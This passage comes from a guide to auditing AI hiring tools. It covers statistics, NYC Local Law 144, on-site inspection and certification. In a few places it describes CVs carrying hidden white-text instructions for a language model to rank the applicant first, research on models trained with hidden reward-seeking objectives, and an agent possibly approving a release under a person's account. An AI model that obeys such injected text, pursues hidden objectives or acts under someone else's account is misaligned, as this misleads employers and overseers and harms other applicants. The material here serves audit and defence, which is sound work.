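Some failures should almost never happen. The firm might say that it has repaired the text extraction and that the tool now reads two-column CVs properly. If the tool still misreads a proportion p of them, the chance that it reads n randomly chosen ones correctly is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs that chance to be at most 5%, so

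n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The numbers in the middle column are roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. They grow quickly as the failure rate falls, so ruling out rare failures takes far more test cases than ruling out common ones. Even after 59 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be just under 5%. If customers receive 30,000 two-column CVs a year, that would mean almost 1,500 misread applications.

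The formula assumes that each case is drawn separately and at random from the CVs that people really send. Fifty-nine CVs made from the same template amount to little more than one case. The auditor must also decide before testing whether to allow a failure. An auditor who plans for 59 cases, sees one fail and then extends the test to 93 gives the tool a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%. If the firm fixes the fault and wants a retest, the auditor needs new cases.

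For errors that everyone expects to see sometimes, the auditor estimates a rate instead. Suppose the tool disagrees with the panel on 80 of 1,000 applications, an error rate of 8%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many applications. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It does not allow for a careless panel or for applications that differ from those the tool will receive next year.

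### Accuracy by subgroup

A system's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group. Mökander cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested systems that classify photographs of people by gender. The systems were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

Margins of error are wider for subgroups because they contain fewer cases. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants have had a career break and the error rate among them is also 8%, the margin is about 7.5 points, giving a range of 0.5% to 15.5%. The simple formula is rough for so few cases, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 3% to 19%. To reduce the margin for this group to 1.7 points, the auditor would need 1,000 applicants with career breaks. A random sample would need about 20,000 applications to include that many, so it takes less work to select such applicants deliberately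 and reduce their weight when calculating the overall rate.

Even a small subgroup can show a large difference in error rates. If 10 of the 80 errors fall on the 50 applicants with career breaks, their error rate is 20% (range roughly 9% to 31%), compared with 7.4% (range about 6% to 9%) for the other 950 applicants. The auditor should then check how many of the errors are wrongful rejections, because these harm applicants far more than wrongful recommendations do. An auditor who compares 20 subgroups should expect about one to look unusual by chance, and should confirm any surprising result on new applications before recording a failure.

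Equal accuracy and equal selection rates can conflict. Suppose the panel would accept 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the tool recommends exactly those 80 people. It matches the panel's decisions perfectly, but it selects women at only 0.6 times the rate of men. To reach 0.8, it would have to recommend ten women whom the panel would reject, or turn away 13 men whom the panel would accept. If the recruiters are biased against women, those ten women may be good candidates, and the tool's perfect accuracy only shows that it has copied the bias.

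The auditor cannot calculate which measure of fairness matters, so the criteria have to specify it. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 specialists, who held different ideas of fairness. Some wanted similar selection rates among comparable people, and others wanted the outcome to stay the same if only the person's group changed. Most thought the right definition depended on how the system was used. Freiberger and Buchmann also warn that a system can satisfy a mathematical definition and still be unfair.

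### Altering the inputs

The auditor can find out what influences a score by changing one detail of a CV and submitting it again. This is easier than Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on human recruiters, because the same tool can score both versions without the first affecting the second.

The auditor could take 500 real CVs and make a copy of each with a one-year career break added. Suppose the system gives both CVs the same verdict in 440 pairs, recommends only the original in 48, and recommends only the copy with the break in 12. If the break had no systematic effect, the 60 changes would split roughly evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in 100,000. The break causes a net loss of 36 recommendations among the 500 applicants, or 7.2%. Comparing two separate groups of 500 would be less precise, because the applicants would also differ in other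 ways.

Some changes to a CV should affect the score. If the auditor deletes a nurse's professional registration, the score for a nursing job ought to fall. The auditor needs tests like this as well as tests in which the score should stay the same, because a tool that gave everyone 70 would pass all of the second kind. The altered CVs must also be believable. If the auditor adds a career break but leaves two jobs overlapping it, the tool may be reacting to the contradiction rather than the break.

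Other alterations imitate ordinary differences between CVs or deliberate cheating. The auditor can save the CV in another format, reorder its sections, replace a job title with a synonym or add spelling mistakes. Applicants sometimes hide keywords from recruiters by adding them in white text on a white background, which the software can still read. If the tool uses a language model, the hidden text could be an instruction to rank the applicant first. The auditor will usually learn more from a few dozen attempts by someone who knows these tricks than from thousands of random changes, but these attempts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real applicants will use the same tricks.

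### Testing on different applications

Test results hold only for job applications similar to those tested. If most of those were for warehouse jobs, a hospital can't assume the system will be as accurate on applications for nursing jobs. The auditor should therefore report results separately for the main types of job and, if possible, use applications from an employer whose data the firm did not use for training.

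The tool's accuracy can also decline over time, because job titles change and many applicants now write their CVs with a language model, which makes weak and strong applications read more alike. The auditor can check for this by grouping the test applications by month and comparing error rates. If the tool makes errors on 8% of 1,000 applications from January and 12% of 1,000 from June, the difference is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.6, so the decline is probably real. The firm can use this result to estimate how soon it may need to retrain the tool, but it still has to watch for changes between audits.

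If nobody has labelled the recent applications, the auditor can at least compare them with the training data. A large increase in CVs in a second language, for instance, is a reason to have the panel focus on those CVs, though it doesn't prove that the tool has got worse.

### Outputs that vary and have no single right answer

Suppose the firm uses a generative model to summarise applicants, and the auditor runs 200 CVs five times each to see how much the summaries vary. The 1,000 summaries are worth fewer than 1,000 independent cases, because summaries of the same CV tend to share faults. If m is the number of CVs, k the number of runs and ρ the correlation between runs of the same CV, the effective number of cases is

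m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 summaries estimate the average about as precisely as 333 independent cases would. With a correlation of 1, that number falls to 200 and the repeat runs add nothing. An auditor who wants a precise average should therefore collect more CVs before adding more runs.

Repeat runs measure consistency. If a recommendation changes between runs, the applicant's chances depend partly on luck. The average can hide this, so the auditor should also report the share of applicants whose recommendation changed at least once. Five runs have only a 41% chance of showing a fault that occurs in one run in ten.

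The auditor has no reference summary to compare with, and two good summaries may share hardly any words, but some faults are easy to spot. A summary should not invent a qualification, leave out one that the job requires, or mention that the applicant is pregnant. The auditor can turn these rules into a short checklist and have two people apply it without knowing which version of the system wrote each summary.

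Raw agreement between the two raters can be misleading. If each passes 90% of the summaries, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Raters who agree on 90% of these summaries get (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre and suggests that the checklist is too vague. A language model can apply the checklist to many more summaries, but the auditor should first compare its ratings with people's on a sample, particularly if the rating model belongs to the same family as the model under test.

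### What different levels of access allow

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example at the CV firm |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Measuring error rates and submitting altered CVs |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate figures as well | Seeing a score fall even though the verdict stays the same |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal calculations | Searching directly for the words that move a score most |
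| Outside the box | Training data, code, documents and the firm's own test results | Checking whether test applications were in the training data |

In 2024 researchers disagreed about how much access an audit needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with white-box access could mount stronger attacks, examine how a model reaches its outputs and retrain copies of it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to have the information in the table's last row. Cen and Alur defended black-box access as the minimum because it reveals no trade secrets, works for any type of model and is cheap enough to repeat often. The same test remains usable when the developer changes the training method. They thought auditors would sometimes need more access, but often not to the whole training process.

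Researchers have since studied the question by planting a fault in a language model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring programs used in training would reward, including behavior they rewarded by mistake. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the parameters and the training data discovered the hidden objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the evidence is weak because only one team failed, and it lacked the training data as well as the parameters.

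A larger experiment in 2026 suggested the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. They gave an automated investigator different sets of tools and counted its successes. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts.

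Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When simple prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, language models treated candidates of different races and sexes about equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Finding this gap required only queries. The researchers then used white-box access to alter how the models represented race and sex internally, which reduced the gap to below 2.5%.

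For the CV tool, realistic test cases probably matter more than white-box access to the parameters. White-box access is most useful for finding the cause of a fault, or for looking for faults that nobody has thought to test for. An auditor who can ask for only one thing beyond queries should usually ask for the training data and the records about it. The EU AI Act gives notified bodies access in roughly that order.

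### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a test of automated hiring tools and specifies one statistic for it. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has conducted a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The same rules apply to promotions and to employment agencies. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

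The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having the audit done. The CV firm needs an audit if it uses its own tool to fill jobs in New York. Each of its customers there needs one too, though the firm may arrange an audit that they share. An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or employer or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

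The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs no audit if its recruiters give the CV tool's score and the cover letter equal weight. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

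The required statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 400 women and 500 men apply, and the tool recommends 120 of the women and 200 of the men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

- Women's selection rate: 120 / 400 = 0.30
- Men's selection rate: 200 / 500 = 0.40
- Impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

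The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The calculations do not cover age, disability, or career breaks.

A ratio of 0.75 does not breach Local Law 144. The law requires the employer to have the ratio calculated and to publish it, but sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that the result does not oblige the employer to take any particular action. The "bias audit" is therefore closer to an evaluation than to an audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Under the federal "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though Gerchick and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal definition of discrimination.

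### What one ratio leaves out

The ratio of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.90, based on a standard error for its logarithm of √(0.70/120 + 0.60/200), or about 0.094. The auditor can be confident that the tool recommends women less often than men, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.71 to 0.795. The city has set no standard for statistical significance and does not require a margin of error.

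The uncertainty is greatest for small groups. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. In another example, with 168 applicants, one of the two groups with the highest rate consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have dropped by a quarter. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

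For tools that produce scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of where the employer sets its cut-off. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

Employers may also pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. At a larger employer, the same tool recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. When the auditor combines the figures, the ratio is 0.99, and both employers can publish it.

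Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer it, for example from names. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the ratio. If the CV tool had also assessed 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women it rejected, the women's rate would be 120/500 and the ratio 0.60. If all were women it recommended, the rate would be 220/500 and the ratio 1.10. Both cases are extreme, but they show that when many answers are missing, the published ratio of 0.75 could be far from the ratio for all applicants.

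The most basic gap is that the impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large group, yet it would be useless to the employer and unfair to well-qualified applicants. The law's required calculations are a minimum, and auditors may add error rates or tests with altered CVs. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported results only for the groups the law lists.

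### The published audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law permits when there is too little historical data. The city sets no requirements for test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

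In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Such ratios involved race, or race combined with sex, but never sex alone. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. If these applicants all belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the applicants with known data, the figure was 28%. One auditor declared that tools "passed" although demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

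Companies that sell such audits also have complaints. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building software for these audits at the firm Eticas.ai. It lists the data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratio among the problems that other cities should address before copying the law.

### Compliance and enforcement

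For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

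According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in that study's reports exceeded 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that half of all audits include a ratio below 0.8, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and only one needs to be that low. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the favourable figures. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool or conclude that it never needed an audit, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools as a whole look better than they are.

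The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also identified at least 17 potential violations in the published audits of 32 companies, in which the department had identified one problem.

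Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits itself. The possible violations concerned the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the department had not checked the far larger number that hadn't published anything. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

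There are so few audits because of poor enforcement and a narrow definition, and the city could correct both without changing which statistic employers publish. But even if every employer complied, the published ratio would not show applicants whether the tool makes more mistakes about some people than others, or how it treats a career break. With so few audits, nobody has properly tested whether publication alone would push employers towards fairer tools.

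The city has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

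## Inspecting the site and watching people work

Auditors can visit the places where people build and use the tool, or connect to its systems remotely, and compare what they find with the files and the test results. They can check whether version 3.4, the version they tested, is the model that scores the employer's applicants; otherwise the test is not useful to the employer. They can also check whether recruiters read every application marked "not recommended", since the rule requiring this helps applicants only if recruiters follow it. Ema and colleagues want AI services audited during operation as well as development, because companies regularly retrain the AI, and a poorly managed service can become inaccurate.

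### Stage 2

In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, most of the inspection happens in stage 2, when the auditors must confirm, according to NABCB's checklist, that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. At the CV firm, they would have about seven auditor-days for this.

The certification body agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, and the client may object to any auditor. On the first day, the team leader holds an opening meeting with management to confirm the scope, the timetable, the confidentiality rules and the circumstances in which the team would stop early. The meeting is mostly a formality, but the auditors can use it to check whether the people they need are available.

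Auditors then gather evidence from interviews, observation and records. An auditor might ask a recruiter how she handles rejected applications, watch her handle the next ten, and select 25 more from last month's log. IT auditors do much the same in a walkthrough, but usually with only one item. "Show me the last one you did" is a better request than "Do you read them all?", because the recruiter can tell what answer is expected to the second. If the three sources disagree, the log deserves the most weight because it records work done before the visit.

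A guide from the firm normally accompanies each auditor to arrange meetings, explain things and witness what the auditor finds. Guides are not allowed to interfere, but a recruiter is unlikely to admit to skipping applications if the guide is her manager. The rules allow the person being examined to act as the guide, so her manager need not be there.

LRQA meets the client every day to discuss findings. It also tests samples of the controls that affect product quality, taking into account how many AI products the client sells or how many people use them. If auditors discover an immediate and serious risk, the team leader must report it to the client without waiting for the audit to end. A tool that is rejecting every two-column CV would probably count as such a risk.

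At the closing meeting, the team leader presents the conclusions, any nonconformities and a recommendation on certification, and agrees with the client on a deadline for its response. The auditors may not suggest what caused a nonconformity, and they must remind the client that they saw only a sample.

### Following one release

The document review showed that version 3.4 went live in June without an accuracy test. To find out how that happened, an auditor can follow the release from the first request to installation, talking to each person who handled it.

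Suppose a customer complained that scoring was slow, and an engineer made the program faster. She shows the auditor how she did it. Her script also retrained the model on the spring's applications, as it does every time she runs it. The firm's release form asks whether the model has changed and requires an accuracy test if it has. She answered no because she had worked only on speed, and the product manager approved the release as the form described it.

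The interviews show that the form lets a retrained model through without the test whenever an engineer doesn't think of the work as retraining, though the file alone suggested one forgotten test. The auditor should therefore check whether the script also retrained the model in other releases that engineers described as minor.

### Matching the live model to the tested one

The auditor who tested version 3.4 recorded the hash of its file. On site, an auditor asks an engineer to compute the hash of the model file on the server that handles customers' applications, and watches the screen. A hash copied from a document might not match the file now on the server.

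If the hashes match, the files are identical, but customers might still be using a different version. The firm may have updated only some of its servers, or it may send a tenth of applications to an experimental version. The program may still be running an older file that it loaded when it last started. The hash covers only the model, so the auditor has to check the text-extraction software and the cut-off separately.

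The auditor can also submit CVs from the earlier test through the ordinary upload page and compare the scores. If the model is frozen, the scores should match. If the firm sends a random tenth of applications to another version, the chance that none of 20 CVs reaches that version is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. With 29 CVs, the chance falls below 5%. This assumes the other version would give each CV a noticeably different score.

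Two model files with different hashes may still behave the same way. Engineers often convert a model to a more compact format before installing it, which changes the file and may shift some scores slightly. If they did, the firm should have test results for the converted file.

If a supplier hosts the tool's model, the auditor has no model file to examine but can check which model name the firm's software requests. A name with a date usually refers to a fixed version, while a general name may let the supplier substitute a new model without any change at the CV firm. In both cases the auditor depends on what the supplier discloses.

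### Labels and access logs

Some old application files do not show clearly whether a recruiter invited the applicant, so the firm's labellers must decide. The instructions may require two people to label each of these files independently. An auditor who sits with a labeller may notice that the second person's screen already displays the first person's answer, so their agreement means little. The log also shows how fast people work. For example, someone who labels 400 applications an hour spends nine seconds on each. The auditor can ask labellers to relabel some of last month's applications without seeing their old answers, and count how many labels change.

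The auditor should check the access logs for every account that can change labels, model files or the cut-off, including accounts that software uses. If the log shows that the release manager approved version 3.4 at 3 a.m. and she does not remember doing so, a script or coding agent may have used her account, and perhaps no person approved the release.

### When recruiters rarely overrule the tool

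Suppose the tool rejected 2,000 applicants for the firm's own vacancies last quarter, and the recruiters who reviewed these rejections overturned 20, or 1%. The tool may have made few mistakes, or the recruiters may be clicking "agree" without reading.

The auditor can start by checking how long recruiters kept each CV open. Four seconds is too short to read one, although it may be enough to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. The auditor can also check whether the screen requires recruiters to write a reason only when they disagree with the tool, since this discourages them from disagreeing.

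A second review gives stronger evidence. The auditor draws 200 of the 1,980 rejections that stood, mixes them with applications that the tool recommended, and has a panel of recruiters judge them without seeing the tool's output. If the panel would accept 24 of the 200, the original recruiters probably missed about 240 wrongful rejections. Assuming their 20 corrections were right, they caught 20 out of about 260, or 8%. If the panel would accept only two, the original recruiters missed about 20 and caught half, although with so few cases the number missed could be anywhere from two or three to about 70.

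The firm can also plant errors. It adds 30 invented but clearly suitable applicants to the queue, marks them "not recommended" and counts how many the recruiters select anyway. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

| Evidence | Good model, attentive recruiters | Poor model, inattentive recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that recruiters overturned | 20 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
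| Typical time with the CV open | 50 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Remaining rejections that the panel would accept | 2 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Planted errors that recruiters caught | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Recruiters may also be inattentive even when the model is good. The panel would then find few wrongful rejections, and auditors could tell only from the reading times and the planted errors that the recruiters would probably not notice if the model got worse. A high override rate does not guarantee good oversight either, since recruiters may be overturning correct verdicts.

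Planting errors takes weeks, so auditors with a few days on site will rarely do it themselves, but they can ask whether the firm does and look at the results. They can also watch recruiters at work, though people read more carefully with an auditor beside them. To measure this effect, auditors can compare that day's reading times with those from an ordinary week.

### Where the site is

The CV firm's engineers may share an office while its recruiters work partly from home. A contractor abroad may label some of the data, and the model may run in a cloud company's data centre. ISO/IEC 42006 defines a "virtual site" as an online environment where people can work regardless of location, and it includes remote techniques as a relevant part of the audit plan for such sites. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, even an "on-site" audit can include remote access to electronic sites.

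The firm's cloud account is more useful to the auditors than a visit to the data centre, because it shows what is running, who installed it and when. At the data centre they would see racks of machines and learn very little about the CV tool. The cloud company's own audit reports already cover the locks and the power supply.

If the firm had six recruiting offices that all did the same work, the auditors could visit a sample of them, provided they documented their reasons for the choice. They could not use sampling to skip the engineers, whose work is different. The firm's risk assessment has to cover the work it outsources to the labelling contractor, but the auditors have no right to enter the contractor's premises unless the firm obtains that right in its contract.

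Before auditing anything remotely, the certification body must analyse the risks and document its reasons. It must consider the equipment on both sides, the client's sector, the type of audit, the competence of the people involved, how earlier remote audits of the client went, and the scope of the certificate. It may not audit remotely if the analysis finds unacceptable risks to the audit's effectiveness. The plan and the report must state clearly whether any of the work was remote. The clause sets no maximum share for remote work.

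The auditors could examine the CV firm's releases and access logs remotely with little loss, because they would be looking at a screen either way. They should choose the records themselves and watch the engineer open them live. They should visit the recruiters and labellers in person if they can, because a shared screen would not show, for example, a note on the wall telling recruiters to skip everyone who scored below 40.

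### The PIP breast implants

The PIP case shows the limits of inspection. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits did not uncover the unapproved silicone in the company's breast implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland also never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French health products agency discovered the silicone when it inspected PIP in March 2010.

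Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect business records or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence of a problem. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that notified bodies exist to protect the devices' end users, but national law determines whether they can claim damages.

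French courts therefore had to decide whether there had been such evidence. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV*. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the highest court was applying the European judgment. In a separate case in 2021, the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland liable and accepted the claims of 13,456 women. The court explained in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that several years' records showed an obvious mismatch between the approved gel PIP bought and the implants it made.

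The highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the finding of negligence in May 2023. Its ruling, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), recounts that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but left the figures for the approved gel unchanged. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they had access to the evidence. The mismatch justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. Asking the supplier of the approved gel would also have confirmed the fraud.

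The Cour de cassation sent most of the rest of the case to Lyon, because the appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from 2001 onwards, before the fraud began. In a parallel ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation counted repeated problems with sterilisation and complaints handling among the warning signs. It also faulted the French subsidiary's auditors for playing down the problems they found and growing closer to the client.

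TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. The company maintains that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. Its lawyers also argued that comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made was complicated, because PIP bought many materials and kept stocks, and that nobody would do it without a reason for suspicion. Their argument holds for ordinary year-to-year variation, but not for a year in which PIP bought no gel.

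### Unannounced visits

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices make unannounced visits at least every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires such visits at random times, at least once every five years, and requires the notified body to test samples. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so even a five-year interval would have meant at least one unannounced visit during it.

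In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rule. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would limit unannounced audits to what Hogan Lovells' *European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR* calls "for-cause" situations. According to Arthur Cox's *MDR/IVDR*, it would also let notified bodies replace on-site audits with remote ones, which they could previously do only as an exception during the Covid pandemic.

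MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, replies to critics that notified bodies could still arrive unannounced where there is a genuine need, and would spend less time on routine checks that add little to safety. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, objects that the proposal weakens several safeguards at once, according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*. The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of inspection companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that unannounced audits would largely disappear. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers pay notified bodies for the audits.

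The PIP case supports the critics. The auditors had cause for a surprise visit in 2004 but did not recognise it, and random visits do not require anyone to be suspicious first.

### What the case means for AI audits

AI auditors can easily adapt the comparison of purchases with output. Suppose the CV firm billed its customers for 60,000 scored applications in September, but the log for version 3.4 contains only 48,000. The auditors should find out what scored the other 12,000. Billing records are good evidence of how many applications were scored because the firm has a strong interest in keeping them complete.

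Customers can also supply evidence that the firm cannot alter. An auditor could ask an employer for 100 CVs from last July, along with the scores the employer received at the time, and run the CVs through the version it tested. If the scores match, the employer was almost certainly getting that version in July. If they don't, the reason should be in the release log. This is like taking implants from a hospital's stock and analysing the gel, but much cheaper. The check works poorly for models whose outputs vary randomly, and the employer needs a lawful basis for sharing the CVs.

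A surprise visit is less useful for checking which model is live, because an engineer could switch models while the auditors were signing in, whereas PIP's staff had to hide physical material. Finding a different model is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than finding a different gel. Any unapproved gel was a breach, but a model that differs from the tested one may be an approved update. Surprise is more useful for observing recruiters and labellers, who cannot prepare for a visit they don't expect.

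The French rulings concern medical devices, and it is uncertain whether courts would hold AI auditors to the same standard. The EU AI Act also does not require the unannounced visits that the European Union made compulsory for medical devices seven years earlier.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body may visit already certified clients at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension. It must tell clients in advance under what conditions it would do this. A first-time applicant such as the CV firm will know when the auditors are coming, so the auditors should draw part of their sample from the months before the firm applied.

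## Deciding on the certificate and keeping it valid as the system changes

The auditors give the CV firm a list of findings and a recommendation, but getting the certificate depends partly on how the firm deals with the findings. The firm will keep changing the tool afterwards, while the auditors normally return only once a year.

### Grading a finding

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classifies a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities under one requirement can amount to a major one if they show that a whole process is failing. Auditors may also record "opportunities for improvement", but according to NABCB's checklist they may not record a nonconformity as one.

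The auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and set out the evidence in detail. Suppose they followed up the untested release of version 3.4 by comparing the model files in all six releases that engineers had described as minor. Their record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.1 (control of planned changes) and control A.6.2.5 (meeting requirements before deployment). The firm's own procedure requires an accuracy test whenever the model changes. |
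| Nonconformity | The firm released retrained models without testing their accuracy. |
| Evidence | In four of the six releases, including version 3.4, the hash of the model file differs from that of the previous version. The firm has no accuracy results for any of the four. On all four release forms, the engineer answered that the model had not changed. |
| Grade | Major |

The grade is major because the firm relies on this test to keep bad models away from customers, and nobody ran it in any of the four cases. If an engineer had once run the test but forgotten to file the result, the finding would be minor. Many cases fall between these two, and the client will usually argue for the lower grade. If the two sides cannot agree, the team leader records the disagreement and refers it to the certification body.

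The record does not mention the script that retrained the model, because finding the cause is the firm's job. The firm must then give the certification body a correction, which repairs the existing fault, and a corrective action, which prevents it from happening again. Here the correction is to test version 3.4. For the corrective action, the firm could set its release software to compare the new model file with the old one and block any changed model that has no test result. An auditor can check the block by trying to release a changed model without a test result. One attempt is enough, as with the licence filter, provided the firm controls changes to the release software.

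The overdue test might show that version 3.4 agrees with recruiters on only 82% of applications. The firm could still get its certificate if it followed its procedure for failed tests and corrected its advertisement, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy.

### The decision

Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has dealt with every major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan for fixing it. A newly certified firm may therefore have known faults that nobody checks again until the first surveillance audit, up to a year later.

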